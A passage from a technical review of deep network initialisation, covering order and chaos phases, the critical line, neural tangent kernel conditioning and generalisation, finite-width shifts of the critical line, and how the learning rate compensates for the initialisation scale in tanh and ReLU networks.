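| Condition number | grows as χ₁⁻ˡ/l | tends to (m + 2)/2 | tends to 1 |
| Largest learning rate | nearly constant | falls as 1/l | falls as χ₁⁻ˡ |
| Predictions on new data | depend on the data at any depth | fall as 1/l | fall as l (χ_c*/χ₁)ˡ |

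Suppose each network trains on 1,000 examples at a tenth of its own largest stable learning rate. A very deep chaotic network then removes a fifth of its remaining error in every step and fits the data within a few dozen steps. A critical network needs about 2,500 steps to reduce the differences between its outputs and the labels by a factor of e. An ordered network with χ₁ = 0.9 and 100 layers needs roughly 2 million steps for the same reduction, multiplied by the constant that depends on the data. If success means only a low training loss, a chaotic start is the best of the three for a wide enough network, although the 2016 maps seem to show the opposite.

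### Fitting without generalising

The same kernel determines what the trained network does with new inputs. Averaged over random initialisations, its final outputs on a test set are

P Y, with P = Θ(test, train) Θ(train, train)⁻¹

where Y is the list of training labels. Xiao and colleagues call P the mean predictor. They centre the labels so that their mean is zero. If P gives every training example the same weight, the labels cancel and the network predicts zero for everything.

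In the deep chaotic phase, the kernel between a new image and each training image tends to the same value, however similar the images are, while the kernel of each training image with itself grows exponentially. The network can therefore change its output on one training image with almost no effect on its outputs for other inputs. It stores the labels one by one, and Xiao and colleagues compare it to a hash function, which maps similar inputs to unrelated values.

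The part of the prediction that depends on the data decays as l (χ_c*/χ₁)ˡ, which defines a depth scale

ξ* = −1/ln(χ_c*/χ₁)

Close to the critical line, χ_c* is about 2 − χ₁. With χ₁ = 1.1, the ratio χ_c*/χ₁ is roughly 0.82 and ξ* is about 5 layers, half the correlation depth ξ_c. After 100 layers, the predictions are smaller by a factor of around ten million.

A trained network keeps part of its random initial output on inputs it has not seen. Seleznova and Kutyniok (2020), in *Analyzing Finite Neural Networks*, calculated the variance this leaves in the final output. In the chaotic phase, it is about as large as the variance of an untrained network's output, so the random part is much larger than the small learned prediction and can give the output the wrong sign.

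Deep ordered networks have the reverse problem. The differences between entries of the kernel shrink as l χ₁ˡ, both in the matrix for the training examples and in the matrix that links them to the test examples. The shrinking factor therefore cancels in P, and the predictions tend to a limit that still depends on the data. For this reason, Xiao and colleagues expect ordered networks to generalise whenever they can be trained. But P describes the end of training, which a deep ordered network may never reach. Seleznova and Kutyniok also point out that with such a badly conditioned matrix, small changes in the data can change the output a great deal.

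The critical line is a compromise between the ordered and chaotic phases. The condition number stays finite, and the predictions fall only as 1/l, where l is the depth. According to Xiao and colleagues, this slow decay explains how critical networks with thousands of layers can still generalise.

A single dropout layer just before the output illustrates the conflict between fitting and generalising. Xiao and colleagues show that it increases the diagonal entries of the kernel and leaves the others unchanged, so even in the ordered phase the condition number stays finite at any depth. With 1 per cent dropout it is roughly 100 times the number of examples. However, the enlarged diagonal does not shrink with depth, so the shrinking factor no longer cancels in P and the predictions of a very deep network go to zero. Dropout improves the conditioning by making each example look different from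 all the others, which helps the network to memorise but not to generalise.

### The CIFAR-10 experiments

To test the theory, Xiao and colleagues trained convolutional networks of finite width on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. They combined 20 depths with 20 weight variances and used SGD with batches of 256 images. Each network had its own learning rate, a tenth of the theoretical maximum for its depth and weight variance, which is the important difference from the 2016 work.

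Deep in the chaotic phase, every network reached 100 per cent training accuracy, but test accuracy was about 10 per cent, the same as random guessing among ten classes. In the ordered phase, training accuracy fell at a depth that followed −1/ln χ₁. In the chaotic phase, ξ* predicted the depth at which test accuracy was lost. Xiao and colleagues ran a second grid with fully connected networks and 16,000 images, so the first result did not rest only on convolutional networks and a very small training set.

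They also computed the predictions of infinitely wide networks directly from the kernel, without training a network. They used 8,000 training images, depths up to 100 and nine bias variances between 0.2 and 1.8, whereas the 2016 grid had only one bias variance. ξ* again matched the depth at which chaotic networks stopped generalising.

The convolutional networks in the training grid passed the output of their last convolutional layer to the final layer as one long list. At large depth, their kernel is almost the same as a fully connected network's. Many image networks instead average over all d positions in the image, which is called pooling. Pooling makes the condition number about d times larger in the ordered phase and on the critical line. In the chaotic phase, it makes the predictions on new data about d times larger, but these predictions decay exponentially with depth, so pooling helps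 only over a limited range of depths. Pooling usually improves accuracy, but Xiao and colleagues found a strip in the ordered phase where networks without it did much better, as the larger condition number would suggest.

St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025), in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, object to reading too much into the limit of infinite depth. They study infinitely wide ReLU networks and agree that, with a fixed dataset, the trained network loses the ability to distinguish new inputs as depth grows. But they prove that, for any set of distinct inputs of equal length, the output remains well behaved and still depends on the input if depth grows at a suitable rate with the number of examples and training stops at a suitable time. At least for ReLU, then, the loss of generalisation depends on the network's depth relative to the amount of data.

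### The end point of the critical line

For tanh, the 1/l decay does not hold at the end point of the critical line, the only place where output correlations still depend on the inputs at infinite depth. Combette and colleagues prove that the kernel at this point becomes exactly proportional to the matrix of output correlations, with a constant that depends only on the activation function.

The recursion for Θ shows why. At the end point the signal size is about 1/(2l), so the newest layer contributes ρ/(2l), where ρ is the output correlation of the two inputs. The slope s is about 1 − 1/l for every pair of inputs. The two terms balance when Θ = ρ/2, so every entry of the kernel is the correlation times the same constant, which cancels in the mean predictor. At infinite width, the predictions of a network initialised here should therefore depend on the data at any depth, whereas elsewhere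 on the line that dependence slowly fades.

However, the condition number now depends on the data. If two training images are nearly identical, their outputs remain strongly correlated and the network is slow to learn different labels for them. Combette and colleagues therefore stress normalising the inputs as well as choosing the weights. Gradients also still weaken as they pass through the network. The derivative of the output with respect to the input shrinks as a power of depth at this point, even with orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve the length of every vector.

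The proof takes the width to infinity first and the depth afterwards. In a network of finite width, random deviations from the limit grow with the ratio of depth to width. Combette and colleagues find that orthogonal weights remove the largest of these deviations. With independent Gaussian weights, they find that the relation between input and output correlations becomes visible only after averaging over several networks.

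### Why chaotic networks failed in 2016

Most of the disagreement with the 2016 maps comes from using the same learning rate for all networks of the same depth. At the chaotic edge of that grid, λ_max grows by a factor of roughly 10¹³ over 100 layers. Schoenholz and colleagues searched for learning rates only down to 10⁻⁶, so even a separate search for each weight variance would probably have missed a usable rate this far from the line. λ_max grows much less in networks that are closer to the line or shallower, and a modest reduction in the learning rate may have been enough for them.

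Too few training steps cannot explain the failures on the chaotic side, since a wide chaotic network should need very few at a suitable learning rate. The number of steps does matter on the ordered side, where the theory and the 2016 maps agree. There the number of steps needed grows roughly as e^(l/ξ_c), so training ten times as long should add about 2.3 correlation depths to the trainable range. Longer runs did extend the range, as the kernel theory predicts, but by more than this estimate. Huang and colleagues found that it grew from 6ξ_c to about 12ξ_c with ten times as many steps.

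The remaining difference is that the theory assumes networks much wider than they are deep. Schoenholz and colleagues give a width of 300 for their gradient measurements. If the networks in the grid were about as wide, the deepest ones had about as many layers as neurons per layer.

Seleznova and Kutyniok ran a grid of experiments that helps separate these explanations. They trained tanh and ReLU networks of width 256 on 128 MNIST images, using gradient descent and a squared-error loss for up to 100,000 steps. They used a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ for every network to stay below the theoretical maximum for all the initialisations. Chaotic networks remained trainable to much greater depths than ordered ones, most of which failed to reach a low training loss at 20 layers. This contradicts the usual picture, in which chaotic networks train no better than ordered ones.

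The run shows that networks of ordinary width can fit data after a chaotic initialisation if the learning rate is small enough. It does not show that ordered networks are untrainable at 20 layers. The shared learning rate was low enough for the most chaotic networks in the grid, and ordered networks could have used a higher one. This put them at the same kind of disadvantage as the chaotic networks in the 2016 grid. The run also measured only training loss, on a very small dataset.

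### Where finite networks depart from the theory

Chaotic networks of width 256 trained, but not necessarily in the way the theory describes. The theory requires the kernel to be almost the same for every random draw of the weights and to stay almost constant during training. Seleznova and Kutyniok tested both requirements.

For the first, they drew 200 random networks at each setting, with widths from 50 to 500, and divided the average of the squared kernel by the square of its average. This ratio is 1 if the kernel does not vary. In the ordered phase it stayed close to 1 at every depth. In the chaotic phase it grew exponentially with the ratio of depth to width, and in deep networks the kernel's standard deviation exceeded its mean. The width of a chaotic network must therefore increase in proportion to its depth for the theory to still apply. Near the critical line, the standard deviation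 was smaller than the mean but not negligible.

The trained networks showed the same division. The kernel hardly changed in the ordered phase, changed moderately near the critical line, and changed a great deal in the chaotic phase, where the change grew with depth.

The theory is therefore most reliable where it predicts slow training. Its prediction that chaotic networks fail on new data is reliable only when they are much wider than they are deep. Seleznova and Kutyniok conclude that deeper chaotic networks "may have very different behavior", since a kernel that changes during training may adapt to the data. Experiments are needed to determine whether this improves their test accuracy. Xiao and colleagues' convolutional networks had finite width and still failed on new data, so finite width alone is not enough to make chaotic networks generalise.

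Xiao and colleagues credit Philipp, Song and Carbonell (2017), in *The exploding gradient problem demystified*, with showing that deep tanh networks could train after the correlations between inputs had reached their final value, but did not generalise. Philipp and colleagues concentrate on training error and set generalisation aside, so their main results concern only the claim about training.

Philipp and colleagues trained networks with 51 layers of width 100 on CIFAR-10 for 500 epochs. In one network, a normalisation step before each tanh kept the signal at a fixed size. At initialisation, the gradient grew 72-fold through this network, which corresponds to a χ₁ of about 1.19, well inside the chaotic phase. Its final training error was 1.9 per cent when they searched for the best learning rate for each layer separately, and 17.5 per cent when they later searched for a single rate for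 all layers. A plain tanh network with σ_w² = 1, the end point of the critical line, reached 16.2 per cent with a single rate and 23.4 per cent with separate rates.

Only one of the two networks had normalisation layers, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the initialisation scale. But it does show that a network can fit its data despite exploding gradients, and that the choice of learning rates can determine the outcome. Philipp and colleagues cite the 2016 experiment as one that did not consider separate learning rates for each layer, and warn that such omissions can lead to wrong conclusions.

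But Philipp and colleagues do not think better learning rates solve the problem. When gradients explode, a useful step can change the lower layers by only a tiny fraction of their size. They prove that, under certain conditions, the number of steps needed for layers to adapt to one another then grows exponentially with the number of those layers. In the normalised tanh network, they replaced the lower layers after training with a linear approximation around their starting weights. This reduced the depth to 15 without a large increase in training error, which shows that the network had fitted its data while making little use of most of its depth.

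## Narrow networks trained on and off the critical line

Finite width moves the critical line as well as making the kernel vary. Caesar calculated how far the line moves, then trained several thousand networks of width 32 and 64 on and off it. Caesar chose a separate learning rate for each initialisation and compared accuracy on test data, both of which were missing from the 2016 grid.

### The distance between two inputs as a random walk

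Take two nearly identical inputs and let D be the squared distance per neuron between their pre-activations. In a network of width N, one layer multiplies D by

σ_w² (1/N) Σⱼ φ′(hⱼ)² ηⱼ²

where ηⱼ is the difference between the inputs at neuron j, divided by √D. In an infinitely wide layer this factor is χ₁, but in a narrow one it fluctuates. For a linear network of width 64, the typical fluctuation is about 18 per cent.

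After many layers, D is a product of many random factors, so its logarithm is a sum of random steps, or a random walk. Caesar gives a simple example in which each layer multiplies D by 1.1 or 0.9 with equal probability. The average factor is 1, so the average of D over many networks stays constant. But a factor of 1.1 and a factor of 0.9 together multiply D by 0.99, so D shrinks in most networks. A few networks with unusually many factors of 1.1 keep the average from falling.

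To find the average step of the walk, write the factor for one layer as χ₁(1 + ε), where ε is a small fluctuation with mean zero. Since ln(1 + ε) is about ε − ε²/2, the fluctuations lower the average logarithm by half their variance. The average change in ln D per layer is then

ln χ₁ + a₁/N, with a₁ ≈ −½ (3 E[φ′⁴]/E[φ′²]² − 1)

The 3 is the mean fourth power of a standard Gaussian variable. The formula gives a₁ = −1 for a linear network and −2.5 for ReLU. Tanh adds smaller terms, because the signal size also fluctuates and the difference between the inputs partly lines up with the signal. At σ_b² = 0.05, these terms bring a₁ to −1.68.

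On the critical line of the infinite-width theory, ln χ₁ is zero, so only the negative term a₁/N remains. A typical tanh network of width 64 is therefore in the ordered phase, and every 100 layers reduce a small squared distance by a factor of about 14. Caesar checked this by sending 200 pairs of inputs through each of 1,000 of these networks with 200 layers. The average change in ln D was −5.29, compared with a predicted −5.24, and the distance shrank for 93 per cent of the pairs.

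### Where the line moves

A typical network preserves small distances when ln χ₁ = −a₁/N, so χ₁ must be slightly above 1 and the weight variance must be larger. For tanh at σ_b² = 0.05, the shift in σ_w² is about 8/N. At width 64 this moves the critical value from 1.76 to 1.88, compared with about 1.90 in simulations. The shift is several times larger than |a₁|/N because raising σ_w² also raises the steady signal size, which pushes neurons towards the flat parts of the tanh curve and partly cancels the increase in χ₁.

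The effect is even larger with zero biases. Near the end point (1, 0), ln χ₁ grows only as (σ_w² − 1)²/3, so σ_w² has to shift by an amount of order 1/√N. Its critical value is about 1.31 at width 64 and 1.13 at width 256.

The same correction applies to gradients. At width 64, Caesar measured the ratio of the squared gradient 96 layers below the output to its value at the output. The median ratio was 0.08 on the infinite-width line and 0.83 on the corrected line. The ratios were almost the same for gradients of an ordinary classification loss on MNIST images.

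For tanh networks on the infinite-width line at σ_b² = 0.05, the mean distance D over many networks grows with depth while the typical distance shrinks. The variance of ln D grows by b₁/N per layer, and the mean of a variable with a roughly Gaussian logarithm exceeds its typical value, so the mean of D changes at a rate of about (a₁ + b₁/2)/N per layer. Here b₁ is about 4, which makes this rate slightly positive. The mean and typical gradients differ in the same way, with a mean ratio of 1.6 over the same 96 layers. Keeping the mean constant would require a weight variance slightly below the infinite-width value.

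According to Caesar, this explains why earlier work disagreed about the shift. Simulations of single networks showed the transition at a larger weight variance. Calculations of averages over networks showed no shift, because they used an expansion in powers of depth divided by width. In that expansion, a small shift in the critical line looks like an ordinary correction to the signal until the depth is comparable to the width.

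Tamai, Okubo and colleagues (2025) had measured a related effect in *Universal Scaling Laws of Absorbing Phase Transitions in Artificial Deep Neural Networks*. They averaged 1 − c over 10,000 tanh networks at a point on the infinite-width line, with widths from 50 to 400. This average fell faster than the infinite-width theory predicts, as if each layer removed an extra fraction μ/N, with a fitted μ of about 0.66. They conclude that the theory is a reasonable guide as long as N is at least μL. Caesar points out that μ describes the average over networks, so it differs from the drift of a typical network.

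For the leaky ReLU, Caesar takes the drift from a 2026 paper by Kogler, Schwarz and Kittle on "Lyapunov initialization". A Lyapunov exponent is how much the logarithm of a small distance grows per step, so their approach also concerns the typical network. For ordinary ReLU, the corrected weight variance at width N is 2e^(5/(2N)), or 2.08 at width 64.

Much of the fluctuation comes from the random matrices. Orthogonal weights remove this part and leave only what the activation function causes. For tanh at σ_b² = 0.05, the predicted a₁ changes from −1.68 to −0.51, and the measured shift was about a quarter of that with Gaussian weights.

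### Accuracy at 32 and 96 layers

Caesar trained plain networks of width 64 on MNIST for two epochs (936 steps), using SGD with momentum. For each rule and depth, Caesar first trained 12 pilot networks at each of three learning rates, spanning a factor of ten, and chose the rate with the lowest final training loss. Caesar then trained 100 new networks at that rate.

For the networks on the line, the first value of σ_w² is for 32 layers and the second is for 96, and the bias variance is small or zero. The other rules use zero biases. The table also gives the number of steps needed to reach 85 per cent training accuracy at 32 layers, and how many of the 100 networks reached that level at 96 layers.

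| Initialisation | σ_w² | Test accuracy, 32 layers | Steps to 85%, 32 layers | Test accuracy, 96 layers | Reached 85%, 96 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tanh, PyTorch default | 1/3 | 11.4% | never | 11.4% | 0 |
| tanh, LeCun | 1 | 94.4% | 257 | 71.3% | 10 |
| tanh, He | 2 | 93.9% | 234 | 56.7% | 0 |
| tanh, infinite-width line | 1.47, 1.24 | 95.1% | 164 | 89.3% | 88 |
| tanh, corrected line | 1.50, 1.31 | 95.2% | 159 | 90.3% | 91 |
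| tanh, orthogonal | 1 | 95.4% | 168 | 94.3% | 100 |
| tanh, orthogonal, infinite-width line | 1.47, 1.24 | 95.8% | 96 | 95.5% | 100 |
| tanh, orthogonal, corrected line | 1.47, 1.25 | 95.8% | 95 | 95.5% | 100 |
| ReLU, He | 2 | 91.0% | 573 | 49.1% | 0 |
| Leaky ReLU (slope 0.01), He | 2 | 91.1% | 553 | 50.5% | 0 |
| Leaky ReLU, slope matched to depth | 1.52, 1.31 | 94.0% | 211 | 92.5% | 79 |

The last accuracy in the table is for the 79 networks that did not diverge. At a third of the learning rate used in that row, all 100 networks trained, with an accuracy of 91.1 per cent.

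At 32 layers, the scale matters little within a wide range. A tanh network with σ_w² = 2 is clearly chaotic, with a χ₁ of about 1.1, but its accuracy was only 1.2 percentage points below that of a network on the infinite-width critical line. At 96 layers the gap was 33 points, though the chaotic networks still learned something in two epochs, reaching 56.7 per cent accuracy, far above chance.

The PyTorch default failed at both depths. It has χ₁ = 1/3, so the 6ξ_c rule gives a maximum trainable depth of about 5 layers. Its accuracy of 11.4 per cent is what a network gets by predicting "1" for every image. The rule is less accurate on the chaotic side. At σ_w² = 2 and zero bias, the correlation depth is about 21 layers, which gives a maximum of almost 130. But the result was already poor at 96 layers, which fits better with exploding gradients.

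Several of the weak results at 96 layers came from networks that are critical in the infinite-width theory. LeCun's rule puts a tanh network at the end point of the critical line, yet only 10 of its 100 networks reached 85 per cent training accuracy. With Gaussian weights, random fluctuations shrink the typical signal at this point by a factor of e^(−l/N), on top of the slow decay that the infinite-width theory predicts. Orthogonal weights at the same σ_w² avoid this added loss, and all 100 networks passed 85 per cent. ReLU at its critical point did even worse than chaotic tanh. Raising its weight variance to the corrected 2.08 made no difference at 96 layers, since this only rescales the output.

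### A wider search over learning rates

In the pilot, the smallest of the three learning rates performed best for the 96-layer networks with σ_w² = 2, so an even smaller one might have worked better. Caesar tested this on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale pictures of clothing. He searched learning rates from one eighth to eight times a base rate, extended the range when the best rate was at either end, and used a separate validation set to choose the rate. The table gives the test accuracy of tanh networks of width 64 after ten epochs.

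| σ_w² | 32 layers | 96 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 (PyTorch default) | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 1 (LeCun) | 86.6% | 69.3% |
| 1.19 (best value found with zero biases) | 86.8% | 84.0% |
| 1.47 and 1.24 (infinite-width line) | 86.9% | 86.1% |
| 2 (He) | 86.2% | 72.3% |
| 2.78 (Glorot's rule with PyTorch's recommended gain for tanh) | 85.1% | 11.7% |

These results are strong evidence that the range of good initialisation scales narrows with depth, even when each scale has its own learning rate. At 32 layers, every value of σ_w² from 1 to 2.78 gave an accuracy within two points of the best. At 96 layers, the network with σ_w² = 2.78 failed to train, and the one with σ_w² = 2 stayed 14 points below the accuracy on the critical line, even at a sixteenth of the base learning rate. The network with σ_w² = 2 was more accurate after ten epochs than after two, when it had reached 58.6 per cent, so slow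 training may explain part of the gap. Each network used a single learning rate for all its layers.

A difference in first-layer weights weakens the comparison in both tables. The standard rules draw these weights with variance σ_w² divided by the number of inputs, but the networks on the line start with smaller ones so that the signal already has its steady size in the first hidden layer. A gradient step of a given length changes small weights by a larger fraction, which speeds up learning in the only layer that receives the image directly.

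Caesar's control runs allow a rough estimate of this effect. They keep the first layer's weights at the usual size and shrink the input instead. On MNIST, networks on the infinite-width line reached 94.7 per cent at 32 layers and 89.2 per cent at 96. The first layer therefore accounts for about a third of the small gap to σ_w² = 2 at 32 layers and almost none of the large gap at 96. On Fashion-MNIST, the same control reached 81.7 per cent at 96 layers after ten epochs, 4.4 points lower than with small first-layer weights but 9 points higher than with σ_w² = 2.

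### What the finite-width correction adds

The correction for finite width had no measurable effect on final accuracy. At 32 layers, Caesar compared the two versions of the line in 1,000 pairs of networks with the same random seeds. The accuracies were 95.146 and 95.140 per cent, well within the error of each other. The corrected networks reached 85 per cent training accuracy 4 per cent sooner. At 96 layers, the accuracies differed by one point, which was also within the error.

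One reason is that the correction moved σ_w² by only 0.03 at 32 layers and 0.07 at 96. At width 32, where the correction is twice as large, 32-layer networks on the corrected line needed 11 per cent fewer steps but again reached the same accuracy. With 96 layers of width 32, both versions did badly, reaching 66 and 68 per cent, though LeCun's rule reached only 31 per cent. A small shift of the line is apparently not enough to make a tanh network train well when it has three times as many layers as neurons per layer.

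The search over scales shows some sign of the shift. On Fashion-MNIST, the best zero-bias values of σ_w² were 1.19 and 1.41, on either side of the predicted 1.31 and both above the infinite-width value of 1. But the search used widely spaced values, and a separate scan at width 32 and 96 layers found a threshold rather than a peak, with accuracy rising until σ_w² was about 1 + 2/N and then staying flat up to 1.5. In practice, a narrow network needs to be in roughly the right region, and the exact position of the line matters much less.

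### How much compression a network can afford

A tanh network is nearly linear at the end point of the critical line and becomes more nonlinear farther along, as the signal grows. The network needs some nonlinearity to represent complicated functions, but more nonlinearity makes it harder to tell which pairs of inputs are more similar than others.

On the line of an infinitely wide network with a smooth activation function, 1 − c obeys

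1/(1 − cₗ) ≈ 1/(1 − c₀) + κl, with κ = ½ σ_w² q* E[φ″²]

For tanh with a small signal, κ is about 2q*². When κl = 2, 1 − c falls from 1 to about 0.33 for a pair of unrelated inputs, but barely changes from 0.001 for a very similar pair. The ratio between the two values therefore shrinks from 1,000 to about 330. Caesar calls this narrowing the compression of input similarities and measures it in nats, as the natural logarithm of the factor by which the ratio shrinks. One nat corresponds to a factor of e, about 2.7.

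To find out how much compression does harm, Caesar sent 128 pairs of inputs with different similarities through random tanh networks and measured how precisely the output similarity revealed the input similarity. At 40 layers, the information stayed constant along the line until q* reached about 0.1 to 0.3, then fell. At all the depths tested, the fall began near one nat of compression, where κL is about 2. Below that limit, the information depended only on the ratio of width to depth. A 40-layer network of width 64 transmitted about 0.8 bits per pair, and ReLU at its critical point transmitted less than half as much.

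This allows about one nat of compression across the whole network, so a deeper network should start closer to the end point of the line. For infinitely wide tanh networks, the rule gives σ_w² = 1.47 for 32 layers and 1.24 for 96. For the leaky ReLU, the slope for negative inputs controls the compression instead. A slope of 0.59 produces one nat of compression over 32 layers, and a slope of 0.74 produces the same amount over 96. The success of these slopes in the table, compared with ReLU's 49 per cent, suggests that compression was the main reason the critical ReLU networks failed.

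Caesar took the value of one nat from measurement rather than theory. A small scan of training runs roughly supports it. At 16 layers and width 64, tanh networks on the line reached 95.7 per cent accuracy with one nat of compression and still reached 92.3 per cent with 3.5 nats. At 96 layers, accuracy was 89.7 per cent with half a nat, 82.0 with 2.3 nats and 36.2 with 3.5. All of these networks were critical, so the differences in accuracy at each depth came from their position along the line. But each setting had only two random seeds, and the differences between half a nat and one nat were small and inconsistent.

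Tamai and colleagues used the neural tangent kernel to reach a similar conclusion, that at a critical point the product κL should be neither too small nor too large. If it is too small, the kernel is almost the same for all pairs of inputs and training is slow. If it is too large, the kernel approaches its large-depth limit and a trained network hardly distinguishes new inputs. They describe their range for κL as rather loose, since its ends depend on how similar the training examples are. They also found that at critical points with a larger κ, a network must be wider for the infinite-width theory to apply.

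### Saturation and the line of uniformity

Very large signals also saturate neurons, which then pass back almost no gradient. *Criticality versus uniformity in deep neural networks* proposes a way to estimate where saturation begins. A small signal keeps tanh outputs close to zero, while a very large one drives them to −1 or 1. In between, the outputs are spread almost evenly from −1 to 1.

The paper measures how far the outputs are from an even spread with the relative entropy, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For Gaussian pre-activations with variance q, it equals

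½ ln(8πq) + π²/(24q) − 2

and is smallest at q = π²/12, or about 0.82. The settings at which the steady signal has this size form a straight line in the phase diagram:

σ_b² ≈ 0.822 − 0.359 σ_w²

This "line of uniformity" crosses the critical line at (2.00, 0.104). Beyond the crossing, saturation increases.

To test whether saturation hurts training, the paper trained 100-layer tanh networks of width 784 on MNIST from many points along the critical line. Except in the nearly linear region close to the end point, the networks learned about equally well up to a certain weight variance, beyond which accuracy dropped. At a learning rate of about 10⁻³, the drop came at σ_w² ≈ 2.5, not far beyond the crossing. At smaller learning rates, it came at larger values of σ_w², up to ten times the value at the crossing. On a greyscale version of CIFAR-10, the decline was more gradual. The line of uniformity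 is therefore only a rough guide to where saturation starts to slow training.

These results seem to conflict with the one-nat budget, which would place a 100-layer network at σ_w² ≈ 1.24. At σ_w² = 2, the compression formula gives roughly three nats over 100 layers, but the networks still trained well. They were 12 times as wide as Caesar's and trained for 30 or 100 epochs instead of two, and both differences probably helped. A wide network adds less noise, so it can preserve small differences between similarities that a narrow one would lose. Caesar's own scan also suggests that width helps. Going from one nat to 2.3 lowered the score by only 0.9 points when the network was four times as wide as it was deep, but by nearly 6 points when width and depth were equal.

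The 300-layer networks had poor accuracy everywhere away from the critical line, so their position relative to the line of uniformity made no visible difference there. Saturation did matter in networks with one or two hidden layers of eight neurons, which are too shallow for distance from the critical line to have much effect.

### Does most of the line train poorly?

*Toward a Physics of Deep Learning and Brains* makes the much stronger claim that points on the critical line train poorly except at very small bias variances. The evidence comes from tanh networks with 300 layers of 300 neurons, trained on MNIST for 10 epochs. As the bias variance increased, the range of weight variances at which the networks trained well narrowed and shifted to larger values. At σ_b² = 10^(−2.2), or about 0.006, no tested weight variance worked.

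The paper explains this through a quantity it calls susceptibility, which measures how strongly the steady signal strength √q* responds to a change in σ_w². At zero bias, the susceptibility becomes infinite at the end point of the critical line. With biases it has a finite peak, which gets lower as σ_b² grows and eventually disappears. Across the bias variances tested, the position of the peak correlated with the weight variance at which networks began to train (0.98 on MNIST and 0.99 on CIFAR-10). The height of the peak correlated less strongly with the width of the trainable range (0.83 on MNIST and 0.58 on CIFAR-10).

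Other experiments contradict the general form of the claim. The 2016 grid used σ_b² = 0.05, eight times the value at which these networks failed, and included trainable networks hundreds of layers deep. *Criticality versus uniformity in deep neural networks* repeated that grid at width 784 and found that networks on the critical line learned efficiently up to about 270 layers.

Compression could plausibly explain the difference. At σ_b² = 0.006, a 300-layer network on the line compresses similarities by roughly 2.5 nats. In Caesar's runs, this much compression did considerable damage when depth and width were equal, as they are here, while wider networks tolerated it better. But compression does not fully explain the complete failure at 300 layers, and no experiment has tested either explanation by varying width, depth and learning rate independently. The safest reading is that networks about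 as deep as they are wide need both a weight variance near the line and a small bias variance.

The two accounts agree on where best to initialise such networks. In the susceptibility experiments, 300-layer networks with zero biases began to reach 97 per cent training accuracy at weight variances just above 1. As the width increased from 200 to 600, this threshold moved closer to 1, in the same direction as Caesar's finite-width correction.

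### Weights with heavy tails

All these networks start from Gaussian or orthogonal weights. Caesar shows that for independent weights with finite moments, the exact shape of the distribution affects only the 1/N correction, not the infinite-width line. Changing the line requires a distribution with tails so heavy that its variance is infinite.

Qu, Wardak and Gong (2022), in *Extended critical regimes of deep neural networks*, drew weights from stable distributions, which have a tail index α. The Gaussian has α = 2, and a smaller α makes very large weights more common. They chose this family because trained networks often have such weights. When they fitted stable distributions to 699 weight matrices from ten pretrained image networks, α was below 1.95 for more than 99 per cent of the matrices.

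With infinite variance, χ₁ cannot be calculated in the usual way. Qu and colleagues instead examined the eigenvalues of the matrix describing how one layer transforms a small change in its input. For α below 2, they found a region between order and chaos where, by their measure, signals should travel through more layers than at the edge of the ordered phase. In this region, a layer expands some parts of the input space and contracts others. As α approaches 2, the region shrinks to the ordinary critical point, so the need for precise tuning would be specific to Gaussian weights.

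To test the prediction, Qu and colleagues trained ten-layer tanh networks of width 784 on MNIST for 650 epochs. Networks that started well inside the extended region could reach 93 per cent test accuracy in under 50 epochs, while strongly chaotic ones never did. Gaussian networks trained successfully for σ_w between about 0.7 and 1.5, or σ_w² between about 0.5 and 2.25. They attribute the size of this interval to the finite number of neurons and expect it to shrink towards the critical point in very wide networks.

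The depth of the networks explains the lower end of that interval at least as well. For ten layers, the 2016 rule allows χ₁ as low as 0.55, even at infinite width. At zero bias this corresponds to σ_w² = 0.55, close to the observed limit. A ten-layer network is too shallow to show whether heavy-tailed weights remove the need for precise tuning, because Gaussian weights don't need it at that depth either.

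Qu and colleagues also used a learning rate of 0.001 for every network in the map, so some of the differences in speed may come from how well each starting scale suited that rate, as in the 2016 grid. A convincing test would use networks of at least 100 layers and tune the learning rate separately for each tail index and scale.

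## How far the learning rate can make up for the initialisation scale

In a plain ReLU network without biases, changing the learning rate can exactly cancel a change in initialisation scale. This does not work in a tanh network, because weights that are too large or too small also upset the balance between layers and change how well the network keeps its inputs apart.

### An exact exchange in ReLU networks

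For any positive number α, ReLU satisfies φ(αh) = αφ(h). Multiplying every weight by α therefore multiplies the signal by another factor of α in each layer. With L layers of weights, written together as θ, the output becomes

f(αθ) = α^L f(θ)

If we also divide the output by α^L, the network with weights αθ computes the same function as the original, so it has the same loss. Its gradient is smaller by a factor of α, because a weight α times as large must change α times as much to have the same effect.

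Let g be the original gradient and η the original learning rate. One step of SGD at a new rate η′ changes the rescaled weights by −(η′/α)g. To keep them at α times the original weights, this must equal α times the original change, −αηg, which gives

η′ = α²η

At this rate the rescaled weights stay α times the original ones after every step, so the two runs always have the same loss and test accuracy. Adam, an optimiser that scales gradients in the same way as RMSProp, cancels the factor 1/α in the gradient, so it needs η′ = αη. This ignores the small constant that Adam adds to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero. Going from He's σ_w² = 2 to σ_w² = 1, for example, means halving the learning rate for SGD and dividing it by about 1.4 for Adam.

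In *Transforming Rank*, Everett (2026) extends the argument to ReLU networks with skip connections, in which each block adds β times the output of M weight layers to its input. Networks with the same value of βα^M compute the same function at the start of training, and they stay equivalent during training if one rescales the optimiser's settings for each weight matrix.

The exchange also works for the first layer of a network with any activation function, because the layer's weights and input affect the network only through their product. Caesar compared two versions of a 96-layer tanh network that compute the same function at the start, one with the usual first-layer weights divided by 2.8 and the other with the input divided by 2.8. After four epochs on Fashion-MNIST, validation accuracy was 84.6 per cent with the smaller weights and 82.5 per cent with the smaller input. Multiplying the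 first layer's learning rate by 2.8 in the second version raised its accuracy to 83.8 per cent. By the formula above, a factor of 2.8², or about 8, would have made the two versions train identically.

### What breaks the exchange in practice

Ordinary training does not divide the output by α^L, so if the weights are too small, the output is close to zero and the gradient with respect to each weight is about α^(L−1) times its usual size. For the first step to change the weights by the usual fraction, the learning rate has to be α^(2−L)η.

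A 30-layer ReLU network initialised at half the critical variance, like the one that stalled for He and colleagues under Glorot's rule, needs a learning rate about 16,000 times the usual one to make up for its small gradients. As the weights grow towards their critical size, the gradients return to normal and the same rate becomes 16,000 times too large, so no constant rate suits both stages. Adam works better because its steps do not shrink with the gradients, unless the gradients fall below the small constant in its denominator.

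A tanh network with a very small signal is nearly linear, so the same calculation applies. It explains why Caesar's networks with the PyTorch default, σ_w² = 1/3, did no better than chance at any learning rate he tried. A 32-layer network with this default would have needed a learning rate about 14 million times that of a network initialised at σ_w² = 1 to change its weights by the same fraction in the first step.

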